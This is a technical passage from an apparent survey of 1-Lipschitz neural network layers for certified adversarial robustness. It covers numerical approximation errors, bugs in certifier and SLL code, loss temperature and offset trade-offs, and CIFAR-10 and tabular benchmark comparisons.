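The comparison by Prach and colleagues is the clearest example of a published layer comparison that reports tests of whether its layers are really 1-Lipschitz. Certified accuracies collected from separate papers are harder to rely on, because the networks may not all have passed the same tests.

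### Approximation errors by layer type

For AOL, SLL, Cayley and BRO, only rounding can break the guarantee, because none of these layers stops an iteration or a series early.

BCOP stops the Björck–Bowie iteration after a fixed number of rounds, often 3 in training and, according to the *Technical Appendix*, more at inference, for example 15. Stopping early sounds dangerous, but the error is on the safe side. One round turns a singular value $s$ into

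$$\tfrac12\, s\,(3 - s^2),$$

and for any $s$ between 0 and 2 the result has size at most 1. Later rounds keep it there. A singular value of 0.1 has reached only 0.33 after three rounds and 0.998 after eight, so an unfinished matrix shrinks some directions but stretches none. BCOP's two-pixel pieces $[P \;\; I-P]$ stay valid too. If the columns of $R$ are not yet quite orthonormal, $P = RR^\top$ has eigenvalues between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. The piece then takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in some directions, which cannot lengthen the signal.

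LOT's Newton iteration has the same property. Each round multiplies its two matrices by the same factor, so the singular values of $VZ_i$ obey the formula above. With suitable initial scaling, stopping the iteration early gives a layer that is 1-Lipschitz but not orthogonal. Rounding is probably a greater concern for LOT than early stopping, and its developers recommend 64-bit precision.

SOC cuts off its exponential series, which can make a layer's Lipschitz constant slightly larger or smaller than 1. For a skew-symmetric convolution of norm $r$, the terms left out after $t$ repetitions change the output by at most $r^{t+1}/(t+1)!$ times the length of the input. With $r = 1$ and the 5 repetitions used in training, this bound is 0.0014, so 26 layers could raise the network's constant by at most about 4 percent. With $r = 2$ the bound is 0.089 per layer, which would be too much for a certificate.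 The 12 repetitions used at inference reduce the bound to about one part in a million for $r = 2$ and to less than a billionth for $r = 1$. Certified accuracy measured with 12 repetitions is therefore reliable in this respect.

CPL and normalization-based layers have the most serious problem, because they divide by a power-method estimate that approaches the spectral norm from below. CPL is also the more sensitive of the two. If the estimate is 1 percent too low, a normalized layer has a constant of $1/0.99 \approx 1.01$. CPL divides by the square of the estimate and multiplies by 2, so its constant can reach

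$$\frac{2}{0.99^2} - 1 \approx 1.04 .$$

Over 26 layers, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would grow to 1.30 with normalization and to 2.8 with CPL. The true constants would probably be lower, but a certificate computed with a constant of 1 would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

The size of the error depends on the matrix and the number of rounds. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues tested the power method on 100 random matrices of size 2000×1000. The estimate was too low at every step, and going from 10 to 100 rounds reduced the relative error only about tenfold. Some runs needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully. A trained layer is usually easier, because the vector it carries over between training steps has been through thousands of rounds.

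A formula that gives an upper bound can return a value that is too low if its code uses the power method. Fantastic Four, a bound that SOC uses to rescale its kernel, takes the smallest of four matrix norms. For one layer of a ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues obtained 2.03 from it with 50 power-method iterations, while their reference value was 2.05. This hardly matters for SOC, because the exponential is orthogonal whatever the kernel's norm, and a slightly low estimate only makes the truncation error slightly larger.

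### Flaws in the GloRo reference code

GloRo's certificates depend on the same power method. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined GloRo's reference implementation and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

One is a programming error in the power method. After each round, the code divides the vector by its length plus $10^{-9}$, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are very small, the vector's length can be far below $10^{-9}$, so the division leaves the vector too short and the estimate of the norm comes out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned 0.0000094.

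To show the effect of this error, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The GloRo code eventually reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at radius 1.58, more than five times the 0.3 at which they tested a normally trained MNIST network. For 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, they found an adversarial example within the certified radius. They built this network to trigger the error, and nobody had published the 98.42 percent figure as a real result.

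Another error was that the code certified an input at every radius if all its class scores were equal, even though such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. Exact ties should be very rare among ordinary test images, so this error threatens security more than reported accuracies. The remaining flaw is that, with weights around $10^{-38}$, floating-point arithmetic gives a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the code certifies everything.

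Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs that a program is correct. Their certifier calculates with exact fractions. It computes upper bounds on the spectral norms once per network, then takes about 8 milliseconds per image. The table compares it with the GloRo code on networks that they trained normally with GloRo's method.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy, verified (%) | Difference from GloRo code (points) | Time to compute the bounds |
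|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | −0.01 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | −0.03 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | −0.22 | 19 hours |

The differences are far smaller than those between most layers in the equal-budget experiment. Underestimating the norm therefore had little effect on the measured accuracy of these networks, although it leaves a gap in the guarantee. The test covered only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, not convolutions or CPL.

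### Gram iteration

The verified certifier uses Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the power method. It starts with the matrix $G_0 = W$ and repeatedly computes

$$G_{i+1} = G_i^\top G_i .$$

Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm $\|G\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after $n$ steps

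$$\|W\|_2 \le \|G_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate this sum, so the bound quickly becomes tight. For the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ from the first section, the true norm is 1.6180, and the bound is 1.732 before any steps, 1.627 after one step and 1.6181 after two.

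Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 steps on the random 2000×1000 matrices. For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues apply it to the small matrix at each spatial frequency and take the largest result. This assumes wrap-around edges and only approximates the zero padding that most networks use. Bounding a whole ResNet-18 took 0.04 seconds on an RTX A6000, compared with 0.71 seconds for 100 rounds of a power method adapted to convolutions.

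Gram iteration takes more time when it is used during training. Delattre and colleagues used it to penalize spectral norms above 1 in a ResNet-18, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 went from 11.4 to 31.9 seconds, compared with 95 seconds using the power method. On ImageNet the increase with Gram iteration was only 5 percent. The Gram iteration penalty brought the norm of every layer to 1, while the Fantastic Four penalty left a layer at 1.1.

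To compare finished networks, researchers would need only one calculation after training. They would compute an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, multiply the bounds and use the product as $L$ in the certificate. Any remaining error would then lower the certified accuracy of the layer type that caused it.

### Rounding in the network itself

An exact certifier still assumes that the network calculates with real numbers, but actual networks round after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that this rounding made some of the verified certifier's certificates false. With the usual 32-bit numbers, false certificates occurred only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. With 16-bit numbers, they occurred at radii up to 0.009, still well below 36/255. A search among the certified test images of the three normally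 trained networks found no false certificates at the standard radii.

An attacker who controls the weights can make a network issue false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers loses the small differences between scores. The network still had an accuracy of 98.33 percent, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent, were false.

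Murray's own certifier closes this gap by requiring a score margin that also covers the worst possible rounding error. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on the rounding error, which cuts the computation for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to minutes. The stricter requirement lowers certified accuracy from 95.40 to 95.17 percent on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 35.95 to 16.96 percent, or to 27.52 percent if the certifier can also measure the rounding error against a 64-bit run of the same network. Most of this loss probably comes from conservative worst-case bounds, since the search found no false certificates at this radius.

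With 16-bit numbers, Murray's certifier could not certify any images. Lower precision makes networks faster, and LipNeXt uses it in training. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the entire pipeline.

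## Comparisons in papers that propose a new layer

Most published certified accuracies come from papers that introduce a layer and compare it with earlier ones. The *Technical Appendix* lists the best of these results on CIFAR-10 in order of publication. The table below gives them in percent and adds a row for the corrected SLL scores, which Araujo and colleagues published in October 2023 after learning of an error in their code. Where they give two corrected values, the table shows the range.

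| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP Large | 2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | – | – |
| Cayley KW-Large | 2 | 75.3 | 59.1 | – | – |
| SOC LipNet-25 | 24 | 76.4 | 61.9 | – | – |
| AOL Large | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LOT LipNet-25 | 27 | 76.8 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 37.3 |
| SOC LipNet-15 + CRC | 21 | 79.4 | 67.0 | 52.6 | 38.3 |
| CPL XL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
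| SLL X-Large, as published | 236 | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| SLL X-Large, corrected | 236 | 73.2–73.3 | 64.6–64.8 | 55.7–55.8 | 47.1–47.3 |
| LOT, generated images | 5 | 81.4 | 69.1 | – | – |
| GloRo LiResNet, generated images | 49 | 82.1 | 70.1 | – | – |
| Cholesky LiResNet, generated images | 49 | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |

The corrected SLL network has about 6.5 points higher certified accuracy at 36/255 than BCOP, with more than 100 times as many parameters. The Cholesky-based LiResNet is another 13 points higher with about a fifth of SLL's parameters, but it was also trained on images from a diffusion model.

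The table only partly supports the *Technical Appendix*'s claim of a clear trend towards larger models for higher certified accuracy. Among the networks trained without generated images, the best at 36/255 is a SOC network with 21 million parameters and a curvature-based certificate (CRC). It scores 5.1 points more than the older SOC network, which is slightly larger. This difference within one layer type is as large as the gap between the best and worst layers in the equal-budget experiment. Similarly, the LOT network trained with generated images has a fifth as many parameters as the earlier LOT network but scores 4.7 points more.

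Differences in certified accuracy at larger radii follow the training loss more closely than the layer type. Between radii of 36/255 and 108/255, certified accuracy falls by 15 points for AOL, about 17.5 for the corrected SLL network, and 27 to 31 for LOT, SOC with CRC, and CPL. AOL and SLL were trained with the same kind of loss, although SLL's design is much closer to CPL's.

### LOT and CPL against SOC

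The two LipNet-25 entries in the table come closest to a comparison in which only the layer differs. Both are 25-layer versions of LipConvNet with similar sizes, 24 and 27 million parameters. LOT is 2.5 points ahead of SOC in certified accuracy at 36/255 and 0.4 points ahead in clean accuracy. However, the two sets of results come from separate papers, and the table doesn't list the loss, activation or training time.

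CPL is harder to put into an existing architecture because, like SLL, it cannot change the number of channels. In the comparison by Araujo and colleagues, the largest CPL network has almost nine times as many parameters as the 20-layer SOC network and takes 163 seconds per epoch, compared with 52 for the SOC network.

CPL leads that SOC network by 1.7 points at 36/255, 2.0 at 72/255 and 2.7 at 108/255. The SOC score at 36/255 matches the reproduction by Meunier and colleagues, the developers of CPL. It is slightly higher than the 61.9 percent in the table above, so there is no sign that they trained SOC carelessly. But CPL's lead at the two larger radii depends on which version of SOC is the baseline, because SOC+, a later version from the SOC developers with the same number of parameters, beats CPL at both, with 48.7 percent at 72/255 and 36.0 percent at 108/255.

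Meunier and colleagues also considered a variant of CPL that evaluates the gradient at the layer's output instead of its input. This variant is 1-Lipschitz for any convex function, with no limit on the step length, but applying the layer requires solving an equation for its output. They dropped the variant because preliminary results were not competitive and training took too long.

### SLL against CPL and AOL

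For SLL, Araujo and colleagues used the network layouts of the CPL paper in four sizes. The largest has 120 convolutional layers with 70 channels and 15 fully connected layers with 4,096 units. The largest SLL and CPL networks also have the same number of parameters, so their architectures differ almost only in the layer type. The training differed, however, because SLL used the loss from the AOL paper and trained for five times as many epochs as CPL.

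SLL Large is closer to AOL Large in size and training time, with 118 million parameters and 55 seconds per epoch against 136 million and 64 seconds. In the published results, SLL Large's certified accuracy was 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than AOL Large's at the three usual radii.

SLL Large's lead over AOL Large required what Araujo and colleagues call careful tuning of the offset. They tried $\sqrt2$, $1.5\sqrt2$ and $2\sqrt2$, and SLL Large beat AOL Large at every radius only with $1.5\sqrt2$. With $\sqrt2$ it fell behind at 72/255 and 108/255, and with $2\sqrt2$ it was 0.1 points behind at 36/255. They compared these results with a single published AOL network.

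Araujo and colleagues also state that SLL Small outperforms Cayley and SOC at all three radii. In their table, however, SLL Small and the 20-layer SOC network are nearly tied at 36/255, with 62.6 and 62.7 percent, and the SOC network's clean accuracy is 6.8 points higher. The claim holds at the two larger radii, where the loss gives SLL an advantage.

### The error in the SLL code

The first version of the SLL code did not compute a 1-Lipschitz layer. Kai Hu, who was working with colleagues on a paper about model capacity and data for certified robustness, noticed the problem and told Araujo and colleagues.

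SLL divides by row sums that contain ratios $q_j/q_i$ of learnable positive weights. To avoid dividing by zero, the code used $q_j/(q_i+\epsilon)$ with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and has nothing to do with the certified radius. This makes each row sum too small by the factor $q_i/(q_i+\epsilon)$, so the layer takes too long a step. In one dimension, with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the faulty layer is

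$$h(x) = x - 2\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{q}\right)\max(x, 0),$$

whose slope for positive $x$ has size $1 + 2\epsilon/q$. For $q = 0.001$ this is only 1.002. Across the 135 layers of the largest network, however, an error of that size in every layer could raise the network's Lipschitz constant to about 1.31. If $q$ falls to $10^{-6}$, a single layer can triple distances.

Araujo and colleagues corrected the results in two ways. They trained with the faulty formula and evaluated the network with the exact one. Separately, they replaced $q_i$ with $\exp(q_i)$, which is always positive and needs no added constant. The results of the two methods differ by at most 0.2 points at 36/255 and 0.3 points at 108/255.

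| SLL network | Layers | 36/255, published | 36/255, corrected | 108/255, published | 108/255, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27 | 62.6 | 62.7–62.8 | 45.3 | 45.2–45.4 |
| Medium | 40 | 64.3 | 63.6–63.7 | 48.3 | 46.1–46.4 |
| Large | 105 | 65.0 | 64.1–64.2 | 49.7 | 46.6–46.9 |
| X-Large | 135 | 65.8 | 64.6–64.8 | 51.3 | 47.1–47.3 |

The correction hardly changes the certified accuracy of the 27-layer network but lowers that of the deepest one by about 4 points at 108/255, as one would expect from an error that compounds across layers. With the correction, going from 41 to 236 million parameters adds only about 1.9 points at 108/255, instead of 6.0.

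With the corrected scores, AOL Large beats even the largest SLL network at 72/255 and 108/255, although it has far fewer parameters. At 36/255, SLL X-Large still leads AOL by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Its lead over CPL at that radius shrinks from 1.4 points to between 0.2 and 0.4, and SLL Large falls slightly behind CPL XL. At 108/255, SLL X-Large still leads CPL by about 14 points, though the two were trained with different losses.

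On CIFAR-100, the corrected SLL X-Large remains ahead of AOL Large at every radius, by about 3 points at 36/255 and 1 to 1.5 at 108/255. For this dataset, Araujo and colleagues also normalized the last layer, a technique from the SOC+ paper that helps when there are many classes, so part of the lead may come from that. Their correction doesn't include new results for Tiny ImageNet.

Araujo and colleagues had tested the original networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of adversarial attacks, but this did not reveal the problem. The largest SLL network classified 70.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at 36/255, well above its claimed certified accuracy of 65.8 percent. A certificate can be invalid even if every attack fails, so such tests cannot replace a check of the Lipschitz constant.

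The equal-budget results for SLL are probably little affected. The *Technical Appendix* mentions a constant of $10^{-6}$ in the division for SLL's rescaling. If Prach and colleagues added it to the complete row sum, it only shortens the step and the layer stays 1-Lipschitz. If they added it to $q_i$, the effect is probably still small, because their networks have about as many layers as SLL Small, whose scores barely changed after the correction.

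### Do SLL's extra weights help?

The weights $q_i$ that caused the error were meant to make SLL's bound tighter. Araujo and colleagues vary the network size and the offset in their published tables but include no network with all $q_i$ equal, so the tables don't test whether the weights achieve this.

For ReLU, a short calculation in the spirit of the *Technical Appendix* shows that the weights add no new functions. Let $D = \mathrm{diag}(q_i)$, and let $T$ be the diagonal matrix of SLL's row sums, $T_{ii} = \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\, q_j/q_i$. Define new parameters $P = WD$ and $\tilde b = Db$. The plain row sums for $P$ are

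$$\sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij} = q_i \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\, q_j = q_i^2\, T_{ii}.$$

ReLU commutes with multiplication by positive numbers, so $\sigma(P^\top x + \tilde b) = D\,\sigma(W^\top x + b)$. A layer that uses $P$, $\tilde b$ and the plain row sums therefore subtracts

$$2P\,(D^2T)^{-1}\,\sigma(P^\top x + \tilde b) = 2W D\, D^{-2} T^{-1} D\,\sigma(W^\top x + b) = 2W T^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x + b),$$

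which is exactly what SLL subtracts. Every SLL layer with ReLU thus equals one without the extra weights. They may still change how training proceeds, because gradient descent takes different steps when the same function has different parameters. Leaving them out would have removed the division that caused the error.

### How the published gains compare with equal training time

The next table compares the differences at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 with those between the best networks after 24 hours in the equal-budget experiment. A positive number means that the newer layer, listed first, scored higher.

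| Layers | Similar in the published comparison | Main differences | Published gain | Equal time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT and SOC | Architecture, depth, size | Training details from separate papers | +2.5 | −1.7 |
| CPL and SOC | Dataset | 236 against 27 million parameters | +1.7 | −1.1 |
| SLL and CPL | Layout, number of parameters | Loss, number of epochs | +0.2 to +0.4 (originally +1.4) | −2.4 |
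| SLL and AOL | Type of loss | 236 against 136 million parameters | +0.6 to +0.8 (originally +1.8) | +1.3 |

The newer layer leads in all four published comparisons but in only one of the four when training time is equal. The reversal for SLL and CPL is the most informative, because the published networks had the same layout and size. When the loss and training time were also the same, CPL was ahead. This suggests that differences in training accounted for much of SLL's published advantage. The network in the equal-time comparison is much shallower than SLL X-Large, so the layers could still rank differently in very deep networks.

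These reversals don't prove that the developers of a layer treated its rivals unfairly, because the differences are small and a single training run can easily be off by a point. But developers have a reason to put more effort into tuning their own layer, as the offset search for SLL illustrates. A published lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that the layer itself is better.

### The conflicting results for Sandwich

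Sandwich is missing from the equal-budget ranking because its gradients almost vanished, but it did very well in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*. Both results can be correct because the networks were very different.

According to the *Technical Appendix*, Prach and colleagues ran into numerical errors when training Sandwich and investigated them with a simpler version. They left out the learnable scaling $\Psi$. Like SLL's extra weights, $\Psi$ adds nothing when the activation is ReLU, because the bias can absorb it. They then measured the size of the gradient at several points in an XS network, with batches of 32 images.

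| Position in the network | Gradient norm |
|---|---|
| Last linear layer | 0.18 |
| After block 5 | 0.10 |
| After block 4 | 0.0082 |
| After block 3 | 0.00078 |
| After block 2 | 0.000056 |
| After block 1 | 0.0000038 |
| First convolution | 0.00000034 |

Each block of five layers shrinks the gradient by a factor of 10 to 15. Over all 25 layers the factor is about 310,000, so an average layer passes on about 60 percent of the gradient's length. The gradient that reaches the early layers is so small that they would hardly change under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of at most 0.1.

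ReLU may cause much of this. If $A = B = I/\sqrt2$, which satisfies the constraint on the two matrices, a Sandwich layer reduces to $\sigma(x+b)$. If half of the units are then inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over all of them, the gradient's length falls to $1/\sqrt2$ of its previous value, or 71 percent. The measured drop is larger, so other parts of the layer or its initialization must contribute too. Sandwich has no skip connection through which the gradient could bypass the activation.

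*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* tested Sandwich in much shallower, fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 32 to 512 units. The networks classified tabular data with 3 to 262 input features, taken from 121 datasets in the public UCI machine-learning repository. If each layer again passed on 60 percent of the gradient, 13 percent would be left after four layers, which is enough for training. The paper also used AdamW, an optimizer that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients and so works better when gradients are small.

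The new method in this comparison, LDLT, constrains several layers together instead of making each one 1-Lipschitz. It starts from a matrix condition for a whole block of layers and factorizes the matrix as $LDL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and $D$ is block diagonal. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when the blocks of $D$ have none, so training only needs to control these blocks. The weights are built from matrices of the form

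$$W(\alpha I + W^\top W)^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

which turns a singular value $s$ into $s/\sqrt{\alpha + s^2}$, always less than 1. With $\alpha = 0$ this would be LOT's formula. LDLT-R has a skip connection around the block and LDLT-L does not.

The next table gives each method's average rank over the 121 datasets, where 1 is best. A difference of at least 0.685 is significant in the test used.

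| Method | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.57 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| LDLT-R | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| Orthogonal | 3.83 | 3.42 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| SLL | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.31 |
| LDLT-L | 2.43 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.14 | 4.20 |
| AOL | 5.11 | 5.64 | 5.60 | 5.73 | 5.56 |

Sandwich ranks first in certified accuracy at every radius but second in clean accuracy, just behind LDLT-L. The difference in clean accuracy is far from significant, with Sandwich better on 62 datasets and LDLT-L on 59. For certified accuracy at 36/255, the average rank is 2.02 for Sandwich and 2.72 for LDLT-R.

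At 36/255, Sandwich beat SLL on 97 of the 121 datasets, with a median lead of 2 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from Sandwich's larger number of parameters. All methods used the same widths, but a Sandwich layer has two weight matrices. The largest Sandwich network had 1.5 million parameters, compared with 1.1 million for SLL and 0.7 million for AOL and the orthogonal layer.

The gain claimed for LDLT itself is less clear. The paper's abstract reports accuracy gains of 3 to 13 percent over SLL, but the median difference per dataset between LDLT-R and SLL is 0.2 points in clean accuracy, which is not significant, and 1.2 to 1.9 points at the four radii.

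On the tabular data, AOL's certified accuracy at 36/255 was typically 19 to 24 points below that of Sandwich, LDLT-R, SLL and the orthogonal layer. This also differs from the equal-budget experiment, where AOL was within about 5 points of the best layer on every dataset. Short training is a likely reason, because AOL becomes nearly orthogonal only as training proceeds, and these networks trained for at most 100 epochs, often on small datasets. All methods also started with the same learning rate of 0.001, which may have suited some better than others.

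Neither experiment shows how well Sandwich would classify images if its gradients stayed large enough. Prach and colleagues report no accuracy for it, and their measurement covers one architecture without skip connections. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* states that additional layers did not change the rankings, but gives no results for deeper networks or for convolutions. Its experiment therefore also leaves out the computational demands of convolutional layers, which matter greatly in image classification. Those demands were the obstacle for LDLT, whose developers say that training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet would require a prohibitive amount of computation.

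## Experiments that change the loss and keep the layer

An unconstrained network can lower its training loss without classifying any image better. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, turns the class scores into probabilities with the softmax function and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. Once the correct class has the highest score, doubling all scores raises its probability. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, proved that an unconstrained network can bring this loss to zero only if its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. When they trained one on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed around 99 percent.

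A 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its weights, so a wider gap for one image can mean a narrower gap for another. Suppose two images of different classes lie a distance $d$ apart, and the network classifies them correctly with score gaps $a$ and $b$. On the way from one image to the other, the difference between the two class scores has to fall from at least $a$ to at most $-b$. It can change by at most $\sqrt2\,d$, so

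$$\frac{a}{\sqrt2} + \frac{b}{\sqrt2} \le d .$$

The two certified radii therefore cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. With $d = 0.5$, an even split gives both images a radius of 0.25, which certifies both at 36/255 (0.141) and neither at 72/255 (0.282). Radii of 0.4 and 0.1 certify one image at both perturbation sizes and the other at neither. The loss determines which split training pushes the network toward.

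The 1-Lipschitz constraint does not prevent high accuracy. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network can only memorize.

### Offset and temperature

Most recent 1-Lipschitz networks use the loss of Prach and Lampert or something close to it. For the score vector $F(x)$ and correct class $y$, it is

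$$\ell = t \cdot \text{crossentropy}\left(y,\ \text{softmax}\left(\frac{F(x) - m\,e_y}{t}\right)\right),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The offset $m$ lowers the correct class's score during training, so the network has to win by more than $m$ to get a low loss. The temperature $t$ controls how abruptly the loss flattens out beyond that point. The equal-budget experiment of Prach and colleagues used $m \approx 0.40$ and $t = 0.25$.

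With only two classes, the loss depends on the score gap $g$ alone:

$$\ell = t\,\log\left(1 + e^{(m-g)/t}\right), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dg} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(g-m)/t}} .$$

The second expression is the weight that training gives to widening this image's gap. The table shows it for $m = 0.4$.

| Score gap | Weight at $t = 0.25$ | Weight at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (misclassified) | 0.97 | 0.71 |
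| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

A gap of 0.2 is just enough for a certificate at 36/255, and a gap of 1.0 is more than enough for one at 108/255. At the low temperature, the image with the narrow gap gets eight times the weight of the one with the wide gap. At the high temperature it gets only 1.6 times as much, so training keeps widening gaps that are already wide. This increases certified accuracy at large radii, but it gives less weight to images that the network barely classifies correctly or gets wrong, so clean accuracy falls.

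Temperature matters more with many classes. Consider an example with 100 classes, where one rival is 0.2 below the correct class and the other 98 are 1.5 below it. Only the closest rival limits the certificate, but at $t = 1$ and $m = 0.4$ it accounts for under 4 percent of the total weight on rivals because the distant ones are so numerous. At $t = 0.25$ its share is 65 percent.

Lowering the temperature has the same effect on the softmax as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant. *LiST* (2026), which studies how well a network's probabilities match its accuracy, notes that dividing an $L$-Lipschitz network's scores by $T$ makes the network $L/T$-Lipschitz. This division changes what the network learns if it is applied during training, but applying it afterward changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii. Training a 1-Lipschitz network with $t = 0.25$ and $m = 0.4$ is the same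 problem as training a 4-Lipschitz network with $t = 1$ and $m = 1.6$.

### From the hinge loss to the average gap

The two-class formula also connects this loss to older ones. As $t$ approaches zero, it becomes the hinge loss $\max(0,\, m-g)$, which gives a weight of 1 to images whose gap is below the offset and 0 to those whose gap is above it. As $t$ grows, all weights approach 1/2, so training maximizes the average gap, counting the gaps of misclassified images as negative.

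Béthune and colleagues examined this high-temperature limit for two classes. (Their parameter $\tau$ multiplies the scores, so it corresponds to $1/t$.) The resulting classifier has the largest possible average certified radius, but they prove that its error rate can be arbitrarily close to 50 percent even when the classes do not overlap. In one of their toy examples, each class has 90 percent of its points in a large cluster and the rest in a small one. The network fits the small clusters at low temperature but not at high temperature.

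They also tested the HKR (hinge–Kantorovich–Rubinstein) loss, which combines the two limits:

$$\ell = -g + \alpha\,\max(0,\, m-g).$$

Images above the offset get weight 1 and those below it get weight $1+\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ favours accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with 0.4 million parameters using cross-entropy, hinge and HKR losses. Changing the settings of any of these losses traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy. With a well-chosen temperature or offset, a small network reached 88.2 percent clean accuracy without skip connections or batch normalization. They partly attribute the low accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to leaving the temperature at its default of 1.

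A low temperature also makes overfitting more likely. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on 2 to 100 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, and those with lower temperatures needed more images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. At high temperature the gap was small even with few images, but accuracy levelled off early.

### The AOL ablation

Prach and Lampert measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 by changing only the loss used to train their smallest AOL network. The figures are percentages.

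| Offset $m$ | Temperature $t$ | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt2/16$ | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| $\sqrt2/4$ | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| $\sqrt2$ | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| $4\sqrt2$ | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| $16\sqrt2$ | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The offset is always about 5.7 times the temperature, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is equivalent to training networks with the same offset and Lipschitz constants from 64 down to 1/4.

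The second and third settings have almost the same certified accuracy at 36/255, so a comparison at that radius alone would show practically no difference between the two losses. But the third has 7.0 points lower clean accuracy, 14.9 points higher certified accuracy at 108/255 and 19.7 points higher at radius 1. The last setting no longer trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy at large radii, because the network is worse than with the fourth setting at every radius, including the largest.

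Prach and Lampert used the third setting for their main results, where the same small network scored 62.0 percent at 36/255 and 47.1 percent at 108/255. These figures are 0.6 and 0.8 points below those in the ablation. If the two sets of figures come from separate training runs, differences of this size can arise by chance, and the 0.4-point gap between the second and third settings at 36/255 is too small to show that either is better.

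This loss explains why AOL Large has a clean accuracy of only 71.6 percent but a certified accuracy of 64.0 percent at radius 36/255 and still 23.7 percent at radius 1. With an offset of $\sqrt2$, the loss trains the network toward a gap large enough to certify the training images at radius 1, about seven times the usual smallest test radius. Networks trained for smaller radii have higher clean accuracy, but their certified accuracy falls faster as the radius grows.

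The AOL paper introduced its layer and its loss together, but its ablation roughly separates their effects. The strongest competitor at the larger radii in its CIFAR-10 table is a 15-layer SOC network with certificate regularization, a change to the loss described below. The next table compares this network with two AOL networks.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
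| SOC, 15 layers, certificate regularization | 76.4 | 63.0 | 48.5 | 35.5 |
| AOL Small, $m = \sqrt2$, $t = 1/4$ | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| AOL Small, $m = \sqrt2/4$, $t = 1/16$ | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 |

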